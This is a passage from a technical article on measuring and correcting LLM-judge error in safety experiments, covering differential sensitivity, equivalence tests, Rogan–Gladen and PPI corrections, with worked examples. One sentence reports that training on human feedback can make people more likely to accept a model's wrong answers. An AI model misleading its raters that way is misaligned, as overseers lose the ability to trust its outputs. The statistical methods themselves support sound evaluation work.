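Teams also often label the hardest outputs, such as those on which two judges disagree. This helps them find what causes a judge's errors, but the resulting error rates describe only hard outputs. Crayton audited one scoring system twice, and its F1 was 0.669 on a sample enriched with difficult responses and 0.916 on a balanced one. Weighting can correct for this selection only if the team knows each output's chance of being selected, as it would if it took every output with a judge score between 0.4 and 0.6 and a random tenth of the others. If nobody recorded how the human-rated outputs were chosen, the team has to model the selection. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, 2026) combines such a model with simulated raters, so that the estimate of a system's quality stays accurate if either component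 is good enough.

### Comparing sensitivity and specificity

With 200 prompts drawn at random from the experiment, and both replies to each of them labelled, the expected counts are:

| | Baseline | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe, flagged | 54 | 42 |
| Unsafe, passed | 6 | 18 |
| Safe, flagged | 7 | 7 |
| Safe, passed | 133 | 133 |

The team compares sensitivities on the 60 unsafe replies in each arm. The standard error of the gap is

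$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{60} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{60}} = 0.071,$$

so $z = 0.20/0.071 \approx 2.8$. Fisher's exact test suits small counts better. It takes the 24 misses as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them between the arms as unevenly as 6 and 18. The answer is about 1.1%.

The estimated gap in specificity is zero, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the 95% margin of error is 5 points. Since 70% of the replies are safe, a 5-point gap would move the measured effect by 3.5 points.

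Fisher's test treats every output as independent. If the audit includes several replies to the same prompt, whether from one model or several, the judge may repeat an error across them, and the test's p-values will tend to be too small. A regression can account for this by clustering the standard errors by prompt, which treats each prompt's outputs as related. The team predicts the judge's verdict from the arm, using only the outputs that the reference label marks as unsafe. The same regression on the safe outputs compares false-positive rates.

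McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the prompts where both arms gave an unsafe reply and the judge flagged just one of the two. Suppose 40 prompts produced unsafe replies in both arms, and the judge flagged only the baseline reply for 10 of them and only the treatment reply for 2. If the arm made no difference, the flagged reply in each of those 12 pairs would be equally likely to come from either arm, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

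*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used several of these tests to see whether judges treat successive versions of AI agents alike. The main dataset had 35 versions of a coding agent, each with patches for the same 250 software issues. The reference label was whether a patch passed the project's tests. Three judges read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch solved the problem.

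Li's main test shuffled the agents' names among patches for the same issue that had the same test result. If a judge's errors depend only on the issue and on whether the patch works, shuffling should not systematically change the differences in error rates between agents. But none of 9,999 shuffles produced differences as large as the real ones for any of the three judges. GPT-5 mini accepted 66% of the median agent's failed patches, with a range of 9.5% to 90.0% across agents. All three judges were more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents. The correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its failed patches, relative to other agents' failures on the same issue, averaged 0.82.

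The within-prompt test is narrower than Fisher's. A judge can treat every patch for a given issue the same way and still have different overall error rates for two agents, because the agents fail on different issues. Differences on individual issues can also cancel, leaving the overall rates equal. An overall gap biases the comparison whether it comes from unequal treatment of the same issue or from the agents failing on different issues, so the bias formula uses each arm's overall rates. The within-prompt test helps find the cause of a gap, since it rules out the explanation that one arm's unsafe outputs were on prompts that are harder to judge.

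Li's agents differ in more ways than a safety treatment and its baseline usually do, and the task was judging code, so the gaps may be a different size in safety experiments. But with 250 shared issues and all the reference labels available, the study is much more likely to detect differential error than a small audit.

### Measuring the bias in the effect

We can estimate $b_1 - b_0$ by giving every labelled output an error score $e$, equal to the judge's label minus the reference label. The score is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct verdict. The average of $e$ in each arm estimates that arm's signed error. In the audit of 200 prompts, the averages are (7 − 6)/200 = +0.5 points for the baseline arm and (7 − 18)/200 = −5.5 points for the treatment arm, which gives an estimated bias of −6.0 points.

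The variance of the score in one arm is the total share of errors minus the squared signed error:

$$\sigma^2 = (1-Sp)(1-p) + (1-Se)\,p - b^2.$$

This is 0.035 + 0.030 − 0.005² = 0.0650 in the baseline arm and 0.035 + 0.090 − 0.055² = 0.1220 in the treatment arm. If the scores in the two arms are independent, the 95% margin around the estimated bias is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0650 + 0.1220}{200}} = 0.060.$$

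The estimate is therefore −6 ± 6 points. The audit provides clear evidence of a gap in sensitivity but only weak evidence on whether the judge's errors biased the effect. Much of the extra noise comes from the false positives, which occur at the same rate in both arms and don't affect the comparison of sensitivities.

For an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 6 points at the usual 5% level, the number of labels per arm is

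$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0650 + 0.1220)}{0.06^2} \approx 410.$$

An audit with 200 labels per arm has only about a 50% chance of detecting a bias that accounts for the whole measured effect. With 100 labels per arm, the chance is 28%, so most such audits would miss the bias.

Other cases need more labels. Judge A from the first example has sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.65, a wider gap than in this experiment, and 200 labels per arm would usually be enough to detect it. But detecting the judge's bias, which was only −3.6 points, would take about 960 labels per arm.

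Two things reduce the requirement. If a prompt tends to cause the same judge error in both arms, taking the difference $e_1 - e_0$ for each prompt cancels some of the noise. The variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_1,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two arms' errors on the same prompt. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Li found a median correlation of 0.22 between a judge's errors on two agents. With that value, the 410 labels per arm fall to about 320.

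The team can also label fewer replies if it only wants to know how far the judge's errors moved this experiment's result, not how the judge would behave on new outputs. The 1,000 replies in each arm are then the whole population, so labelling a large share of them leaves less sampling error. The finite-population correction, which Tang and colleagues also use, accounts for this and reduces the required sample from 410 to about 290.

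A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the variance. Each round randomly draws as many prompts as the audit contains, with repeats allowed, keeps each prompt's outputs from both arms together, and recalculates the bias. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Even a fully labelled dataset can be too small to reliably detect a difference in error rates. In Li's comparisons of agent versions, all 250 issues had reference labels for both versions, but bias from unequal error rates had to reach about 8.4 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a typical comparison. Half of the true differences between versions were under 5 points, so many of the comparisons with no significant bias could still have had enough bias to matter.

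### Showing that the bias is small enough

Finding no significant bias doesn't justify ignoring the judge's errors, because the test may have too little power to detect a bias that matters, as the power figures above show. To show that the bias is small enough to ignore, a team needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the bias is larger than some tolerance and checks whether the data rule this out. The common version passes if the 90% interval for $b_1 - b_0$ lies entirely within the tolerance on both sides.

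The tolerance has to come from the decision at stake. If the measured effect is −13.6 points and the method would still be worth using at −10, a bias of up to 3.6 points would not change the decision. If the measured effect is −3, a tolerance of 3.6 is useless because a bias that size could account for the whole effect. The team should set the tolerance before seeing the results so that it can't choose one that the interval happens to satisfy. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* set margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions in advance for its demographic comparisons, and reported the smallest effect each test could reliably detect.

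Equivalence is expensive to show. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both arms, with 30% of outputs unsafe, so that there is no bias to find. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the team needs:

| Tolerance (points) | Labels per arm, unlimited outputs | Labels per arm, 1,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±5 | 450 | 310 |
| ±3 | 1,240 | 550 |
| ±2 | 2,780 | 740 |
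| ±1 | 11,130 | 920 |

The last column applies to a team that wants to draw conclusions only about its own 1,000 outputs per arm. At a tolerance of 2 points, the team would have to label about three-quarters of them, so it might as well label them all and not use the judge. A small audit can show that a large measured effect is not mostly judge error, but it can rarely show that a judge is accurate enough to measure an effect of 2 or 3 points.

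### Why a gap in precision proves nothing

Precision is easy to measure, since it needs labels only for flagged outputs, so teams may be tempted to compare it between arms. But precision also depends on the true rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, precision at a true rate of 30% is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.30}{0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = 0.885,$$

and at a true rate of 10% it is

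$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = 0.667.$$

A team that labelled 200 flagged outputs from each arm would find this 22-point gap highly significant ($z \approx 5.4$). But the team would have detected only that one arm contains fewer unsafe outputs, which is what a safety method is supposed to achieve.

Equal precision in both arms can be a sign of differential error. If the true rates of unsafe outputs are 30% and 10%, sensitivity is 0.90 in both arms, and specificity is 0.95 in the first, then precision in the first arm is 0.885. The second arm can match that only if its specificity is 0.987. A comparison of precision would miss this difference in specificity.

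### Crayton's audit of prompt conditions

Crayton's experiment shows how these tests perform on real model outputs. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. A response counted as positive if it made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. Some conditions put pressure on the model. For example, the Confidence prompt insisted that the subject existed and asked for an answer without hedging, while the Neutral prompt only asked the model to reconsider. Simple rules labelled the clear responses and passed ambiguous ones to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Crayton got the reference labels from another language model, Mistral Large 3, without giving it the automatic labels or the names of the hypotheses.

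The balanced audit covered 288 responses, with 48 per condition and 8 from each model in every condition. Pooled F1 was 0.916. The counts by condition were much less even:

| Condition | Unsupported claims (of 48) | Missed | False alarms | False-positive rate (95% interval) | Signed error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spontaneous | 27 | 0 | 7 of 21 | 33.3% (17.2 to 54.6) | +14.6 |
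| Soft cue | 10 | 3 | 1 of 38 | 2.6% (0.5 to 13.5) | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 0 | 1 of 25 | 4.0% (0.7 to 19.5) | +2.1 |
| Existence | 16 | 1 | 3 of 32 | 9.4% (3.2 to 24.2) | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 0 | 5 of 28 | 17.9% (7.9 to 35.6) | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 0 | 1 of 20 | 5.0% (0.9 to 23.6) | +2.1 |

The signed errors, taken at face value, would inflate the difference between Confidence and Neutral by 8.3 points. But Crayton tested whether the six false-positive rates differed, using a regression that allowed for differences between models and clustered by question, and got $p = 0.105$. The largest of the 15 pairwise gaps, between Spontaneous and Soft cue, had $p = 0.157$ after correction for multiple comparisons.

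The choice of test matters with counts this small. Fisher's test on the same two conditions gives a $p$-value of about 0.002, or 0.03 after multiplying by 15. But it treats responses to the same question as independent, and the 164 responses in this analysis came from only 102 questions. Crayton's regression is safer, though its standard errors are rough because there are so few false positives.

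So the balanced audit doesn't establish differential error, but it gives no reason to assume there is none. Each condition had between 20 and 38 reference-negative responses. Crayton estimates that about 20 per condition are enough to detect a gap as extreme as the largest one, but that detecting a 10-point gap would take about 292.

The gap in precision overstates how much the scorer's error rates differed between conditions. Precision was 0.83 for Existence and 0.97 for Authority, a gap of 13 points. If the scorer had made errors at its pooled rate in both conditions, precision would still have differed by about 8 points, because the models made unsupported claims at different rates in the two conditions.

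Crayton also collected 550 responses chosen to include more difficult cases and more pressure. On that sample, precision for Neutral was 0.67 instead of 0.96. In the balanced audit, the automatic labels showed 22.9 points more unsupported claims under Authority than under Existence, but in the difficult sample they showed 19.0 points fewer. Neither figure was meant as an estimate of an effect, but a team with only the second sample could not have noticed the reversal.

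The most informative part is a paired audit of 300 keys, where each key is one model answering one question. For every key, the model continued the same conversation four times, each time with a different follow-up prompt. Two language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 responses. "Certainty-only" expresses confidence in the model's knowledge without insisting that the subject exists. "Existence × Directness" tells the model to assume the subject exists and answer directly. Positive effects mean more unsupported claims.

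| Comparison | Automatic labels | Mistral labels (95% interval) | Automatic minus Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +7.0 (+1.3 to +12.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +4.3 (+0.3 to +8.5) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus Existence × Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | +0.3 (−3.3 to +4.0) | −19.0 |

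Replacing the automatic labels with the reference labels removes three-quarters of the first effect, and the remainder is compatible with zero. The interval for the bias excludes zero, so scoring error inflated this comparison, as judged against the Mistral labels. The third effect hardly changes. All the comparisons used the same scorer, so how much its errors mattered depended on which two conditions were compared.

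The second comparison is less certain than its interval suggests, because the conclusion about the scorer depends on which rater's labels are used. The scorer overstated the effect by 4.3 points when measured against the Mistral labels but by only 0.6 points against the MiniMax labels, even though the two raters disagreed on less than 5% of the 1,200 responses.

No human labelled any of these responses. Crayton states that every conclusion depends on the Mistral labels being right, and that two language models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In the balanced audit, the second rater did not label any Spontaneous responses, which is where the scorer appeared to raise the most false alarms. With 48 responses per condition, the separate error rates are imprecise, and the analysis of the balanced audit was exploratory. The work is a single preprint about invented facts rather than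 harmful behaviour. It shows that a comparison can be materially wrong even when the pooled score is high, but not how often this happens.

### When the reference labels are wrong

An audit treats the reference labels as the truth, but human raters, software tests and stronger models make mistakes too. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the signed errors of the reference labels in the two arms, measured against the real truth. The audit then estimates

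$$(b_1 - b_0) - (c_1 - c_0),$$

so any difference in the raters' errors counts against the difference in the judge's.

Suppose that raters are perfect in the baseline arm of the example above but miss a fifth of the unsafe replies in the treatment arm, and that the judge missed all of those replies too. The raters would put the true rate at 30% in the baseline arm and 24% in the treatment arm. The judged rates are 30.5% and 24.5%, so the judge's signed error appears to be +0.5 points in each arm. The audit would therefore find no difference in error between arms, even though the method has no effect and the whole 6-point improvement is false.

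Error rates could plausibly differ between arms whenever a treatment makes unsafe outputs harder for anyone to recognise. Li cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers as correct. In that case, the treatment changes the human raters' own error rate.

Labels that don't depend on a rater can also be wrong. In Ballı's experiment, the cut-off answers still counted as made-up, so the labels were correct for only one of the two writers. Software tests can also produce wrong labels. In Li's study, a separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 489 patches. It could see the official solution and the tests, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the test result on 23% of the sampled failures that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the sampled successes that most judges had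 rejected. When the judges and the tests agreed unanimously, it disagreed on only 3%. So when a judge appears to be wrong, the reference label is worth rechecking.

Li then checked whether the tests were more often wrong about stronger agents, which could explain why judges seemed to accept more of those agents' failures. The share of disputed labels among accepted failures had virtually no correlation with agent strength (−0.003). This makes the explanation less likely, though the reviewer was also a language model and might share the judges' blind spots. A team with human raters can run the same check by having a second group re-label the cases where judge and raters disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree, and comparing the dispute rates between the arms.

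Sometimes the reference and the judge measure different things. Li's study also included customer-service conversations by two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The reference label depended only on whether the customer database ended up in the right state. By that measure, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points better, with an interval well away from zero.

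The reason seems to be a rule in the agents' instructions against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Whether these rejections are errors depends on whether breaking the rule should count as a failure. The same problem would arise in a safety experiment if the judge counted a missing warning as unsafe and the raters looked only for harmful content. They would disagree mostly about responses from whichever arm gives fewer warnings. The team can't resolve this disagreement with more labelling, because it has to decide what "unsafe" means before it can call either side wrong.

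Borderline outputs may have no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many rating criteria allow more than one reasonable label, and that instructions to choose exactly one hide this. If a treatment replaces clearly unsafe replies with borderline ones, more of its reference labels will be arbitrary. If raters can mark an output as "could be either", the team can count these cases in each arm and calculate the bias twice, once treating them as unsafe and once as safe.

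Comparing a judge's scores with a human's can reveal an error without showing which of them made it. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human who didn't know the hypotheses scored raw and refined versions of 20 pieces of code. Each preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, but the gap between the average scores was 2.8 times larger for the judge. Almost all of the disagreement was about the raw code, which was the baseline arm. One rater and 20 pairs aren't enough to determine whether the judge or the human misjudged the raw code, but comparing only which version they preferred would have missed the disagreement.

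### Floors and ceilings in graded scores

Many judges give a score, such as a harm rating from 1 to 5, instead of a label. The limits of the scale can then make a judge look biased towards one arm. Suppose a judge rates every reply one point too harmful, up to the maximum of 5, and each reply's true score is either 2 or 5.

| | Baseline | Treatment | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of replies with true score 5 | 60% | 20% | |
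| Share of replies with true score 2 | 40% | 80% | |
| Average true score | 3.8 | 2.6 | −1.2 |
| Average judged score | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Judge's average error | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

The judge would give any particular reply the same score in either arm, but its average error is twice as large in the treatment arm because more of the baseline replies are already at 5, where its harshness can't change the score. The measured effect is still wrong, as it is when yes-or-no labels have equal error in both arms. The remedy is a better scale or judge, not a search for something in the treated replies that makes the judge harsher.

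Comparing the judge's scores between arms for outputs with the same reference score separates the two explanations. Here the judge gives a 3 to every reply with a true score of 2 and a 5 to every reply with a true score of 5, in both arms. If the judge's scores differed between arms at the same reference score, the error would be differential. Regressing the judge's score on the arm, with a separate term for each reference score, makes this comparison for all scores at once. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers formal tests for systematic gaps between human and model ratings and applies them to six judges.

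It also helps to report how many outputs in each arm receive the lowest and highest possible scores. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which studied people's attitudes rather than a judge's scores, did this for its survey answers, because someone who chooses 5 on a five-point scale may hold a stronger view than the scale can record. On one question, 27.4% of the control group and 27.6% of the treatment group chose the maximum, and a Tobit model, which treats answers at the limits as possibly more extreme, gave the same effect as an ordinary regression. In a second study, the treatment raised the share of answers at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger because the scale's upper limit had hidden part of the effect from the ordinary regression.

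The Tobit model assumes that the scores reflect an underlying continuous quantity with a roughly normal distribution. This is more plausible for attitudes than for harm ratings, where a 1 may just mean that the model refused.

A real bias can also be mistaken for a ceiling effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores influence judges and found that their ratings shifted downwards. The ceiling could have caused this, since scores near the top have more room to fall than to rise, and the shifts were somewhat larger there. But among the cases away from the ceiling, 50 of 60 effects were still negative, with an average of −0.23 points (−0.34 to −0.10), so the ceiling did not fully explain the shift. A safety team can likewise check whether the gap between its arms persists among outputs with middling scores.

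Some judges create their own floor by rarely giving the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage users to treat them as companions, ran its full analysis with two judges. Judge B rarely gave a 0, and its average score for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 from judge A. The two judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). But the effects were measured as treatment minus control, and they were smaller or reversed with judge B for the models whose control conversations judge A had scored lowest. In one set of 24 tests, 22 were significant with judge A and 12 with judge B. The paper therefore presents its ranking of the models as reliable but treats the effect sizes as specific to judge A.

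Outputs of known quality can show whether a judge uses the whole scale. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate answers to benchmark questions already known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also saw the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap roughly doubled. A few plainly harmless and plainly harmful replies, written in each arm's style, would test a safety judge the same way. If the harmless replies score 1 in the baseline style and 2 in the treatment style, the low end of the judge's scale differs between arms.

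## Correcting the effect with labels from each arm

Researchers can also use the labels from an audit to correct the measured effect for the judge's errors. One correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true rate from the measured rate, and another subtracts the judge's average error. Both need separate error estimates for each arm, because a correction that applies one set of error rates to both arms can leave the bias unchanged or make it worse.

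The examples below use the experiment with a false improvement of 6 points. In both arms, 30% of replies are unsafe and the judge's specificity is 0.95, but its sensitivity is 0.90 in the baseline arm and 0.70 in the treatment arm.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their formula solves the equation for the judged rate, $q = (1-Sp) + Jp$, for the true rate:

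$$\hat p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

The numerator subtracts the rate at which the judge would flag outputs if they were all safe, and dividing by $J$ undoes the shrinkage. The corrected rate is (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.30 in the baseline arm and (0.245 − 0.05)/0.65 = 0.30 in the treatment arm, so the false effect disappears.

If the team pools the audit labels from both arms, it gets a sensitivity of 0.80. That is the judge's true average, but it is wrong for each arm:

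| Error rates used | Baseline | Treatment | Effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (judged rates) | 30.5% | 24.5% | −6.0 |
| Each arm's own | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Pooled across arms | 34.0% | 26.0% | −8.0 |
| Baseline's, for both arms | 30.0% | 22.9% | −7.1 |

When both arms share the same error rates, specificity cancels out of the difference, and the correction divides the measured effect by $J$. This is right if the measured effect is a shrunken version of the true one. Here the measured effect consists entirely of the gap term, the part of the bias that comes from unequal error rates, so dividing by 0.75 enlarges the error by a third. With 1,000 replies and 200 audit labels per arm, the 95% interval would run from roughly −13 to −3 points, and the team would report a statistically significant corrected effect when the true effect is zero.

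Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language-model judges and give an interval for it. If the audit uses separate outputs, of which raters call $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe, the variance of the corrected rate in one arm is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right],$$

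where $N$ is the number of outputs that the judge scored. The three terms come from the judged rate, the estimated specificity and the estimated sensitivity. In the treatment arm, with 60 unsafe and 140 safe replies in the audit, uncertainty about sensitivity supplies nearly half of the total. Scoring more replies with the judge reduces only the first term. The factor $1/J^2$ multiplies everything, by 1.4 in the baseline arm and 2.4 in the treatment arm.

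If an audit finds no missed unsafe replies, the estimated sensitivity is 1.00 and the third term becomes zero, which treats the sensitivity as known exactly. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each count, so 20 catches out of 20 become 21 out of 22. In their simulations with 1,000 outputs, 200 calibration labels, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

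The formula can also return impossible values. If an effective safety method reduces the share of replies the judge flags to 3%, a specificity of 0.95 implies a true rate of −2.4%. This can happen by chance when the true rate is near zero, but it can also mean that the specificity was measured on replies that were harder to judge than those in the experiment. Cutting the estimate off at zero hides evidence of this possible mismatch.

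### Subtracting the audited error

The difference correction uses the identity $\Delta^* - \Delta = b_1 - b_0$. It estimates each arm's signed error from the audit and subtracts the difference from the measured effect. If the 200 audited replies per arm match the expected counts, the estimated signed errors are +0.5 points in the baseline arm and −5.5 in the treatment arm, so the corrected effect is −6.0 − (−5.5 − 0.5) = 0 points.

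Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces this method to survey statisticians of the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers know it as prediction-powered inference (PPI), the name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. Mozer also shows that pooling the audit labels from both arms doesn't correct the effect. The average signed error across both arms is −2.5 points, so the corrected rates become 33.0% and 27.0%, and the effect is still −6 points because the same amount was subtracted from both rates. Labelling more outputs doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the pooled error more precise.

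A common shortcut is to use the reference label where one exists and the judge's label everywhere else. With a fifth of each arm labelled, this removes only a fifth of the bias and leaves a false effect of −4.8 points. By Mozer's formula, the bias from this shortcut is smaller than the bias from pooling when both arms have the same share of labels, although Mozer describes it as larger. Unequal shares can create a false effect even if the judge's signed error is the same in both arms. Suppose that error is −5 points, and raters label 40% of the treatment replies but 10% of the baseline replies. The remaining errors are −3.0 and −4.5 points, which adds 1.5 points to the measured effect.

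A later version of PPI, called PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$. Within each arm, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{audit}}),$$

where $\bar y_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of audited outputs that raters call unsafe, and the other two quantities are the judged rates in the whole arm and in the audit. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the difference correction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. Suppose that the treatment audit happens to contain too many unsafe replies, so that raters call 33% of them unsafe and the judge flags 27%, compared with 24.5% in the whole arm. A weight of 0.74 moves the estimate from 33% to about 31.2%.

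When the audited outputs are part of the experiment, the weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)},$$

which is 0.84 in the baseline arm and 0.74 in the treatment arm. A worse judge gets a smaller weight, so as $J$ approaches zero the estimate falls back on the raters' labels instead of blowing up as the Rogan–Gladen estimate does.

For yes-or-no labels, there is an equivalent calculation that needs no weight. The team multiplies the judged rate by the precision found in the audit, then adds the share of passed outputs multiplied by the rate of unsafe outputs among them. In the treatment arm, raters find 42 unsafe replies among the 49 flagged ones in the audit and 18 among the 151 passed ones:

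$$0.245 \times \frac{42}{49} + 0.755 \times \frac{18}{151} = 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30.$$

The correction Schwinn and colleagues used for jailbreak attacks keeps only the first of these two terms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, the full version is as precise as both PPI++ with the best weight and a joint maximum-likelihood fit of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity. No other well-behaved method using the same random audit can be more precise.

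The difference correction and PPI also work for graded scores. *Efficient Inference* recommends estimating the average reference score for each judge score, because one weight may fit poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, the step from 4 to 5 might reflect a much larger rise in harm than the step from 1 to 2. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a similar method for randomised trials, which recalibrates predictions separately for each arm so that their errors average zero among that arm's labelled outcomes and no further correction is needed.

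### When error rates transfer to another data set

Lee and colleagues show that a team can validly reuse labels from an earlier study in the Rogan–Gladen formula if the probability of each judge label, given the true label, is the same in both data sets. The true rates can differ. The difference correction also requires the average error to be the same, and the average error changes with the true rate.

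Suppose the earlier study contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Its signed error there was −2.5 points. In the baseline arm, where only 30% of replies are unsafe, the same judge has a signed error of +0.5 points. Correcting the baseline arm with the earlier study's error would change the judged rate from 30.5% to 33.0%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the true 30%.

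This makes the Rogan–Gladen formula useful when the labelled set was deliberately balanced or filled with rare cases. But error rates transfer between data sets only under the same condition that makes error non-differential between arms. A safety method that changes the style or severity of replies can violate this condition, even if the team keeps the judge and its prompt fixed. Lee and colleagues discuss a weaker condition, under which the judge's behaviour only has to be stable among replies with similar features, such as length, but the team then has to know and measure the features that matter.

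A random audit of each arm avoids the transfer problem, because the labelled outputs are a random sample of those whose judge scores need correcting. The audit still has to use the same judge version as the rest of the experiment. Neither correction can fix errors in the reference labels, so the corrected effect estimates what the raters would have found if they had labelled every output.

### Tests of shared calibration

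Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the effect of estimating a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. In his simulations, the true difference between the two models was 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. He held the judge's $J$ at 0.3 on one model and raised it on the other. When the gap in $J$ reached 0.3, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Intervals from PPI++ with labels from each model contained the true difference at close to the intended 95% rate.

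He then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The arms are two different models rather than a treated model and its baseline, and a positive label means "correct" rather than "unsafe". The answer key supplies the true labels, so each method's error is known.

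Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
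| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, each model's own, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, so the uncorrected comparison favoured the wrong model. The shared correction then more than doubled this error by dividing it by Qwen's $J$ of 0.38. The correction used as many labels as the first PPI++ estimate, but all of them were for Qwen.

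Using error rates from each model removed the confident wrong answer but did not produce a good estimate. For Gemma's answers, Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.09, and dividing by a number that close to zero gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference by about 9 or 10 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. PPI++ is nearly unbiased over repeated random splits, so an unlucky split of the questions may be part of the reason. Fiedler used a single fixed split, and both judges shared its labels, so their agreement is weak reassurance.

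The results on the mathematics questions were less extreme. The true difference was +0.3 points, and the interval for the gap in $J$ included zero with both judges. With Mistral Large, a team that used the same error rates for both arms on that basis would have estimated −8.9 points (−15.6 to −3.0), further from the truth than the uncorrected −4.6. PPI++ gave −0.9, with an interval that contained the true value.

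Comparing only $J$ can miss a problem even in a large audit. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.85 in the baseline arm and 0.80 and 0.95 in the treatment arm, so $J$ is 0.75 in both. If 30% of replies in each arm are unsafe, the judged rates are 37.5% and 27.5%, and dividing the difference by 0.75 turns a false effect of −10 points into −13.3. Fiedler acknowledges that a small gap in $J$ isn't sufficient. When Mistral Large judged answers to his engineering questions, the interval for the gap in $J$ included zero, but specificity was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.80 for Qwen's. The shared correction gave an estimated difference of +20.8 points when the true difference was +1.2.

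### How precise the corrected effect is

When raters label a random $n$ of an arm's $N$ outputs, the variance of each estimate of the true rate has the form

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + V\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The first term would remain even if raters labelled everything, because another set of prompts would give a slightly different rate. $V$ depends on the method, and the table shows $V$ for the running example, with the resulting margins for the effect when $N$ is 1,000 and $n$ is 200 in each arm. The margins treat the two arms as independent.

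| Method | $V$, baseline | $V$, treatment | 95% margin (points) |
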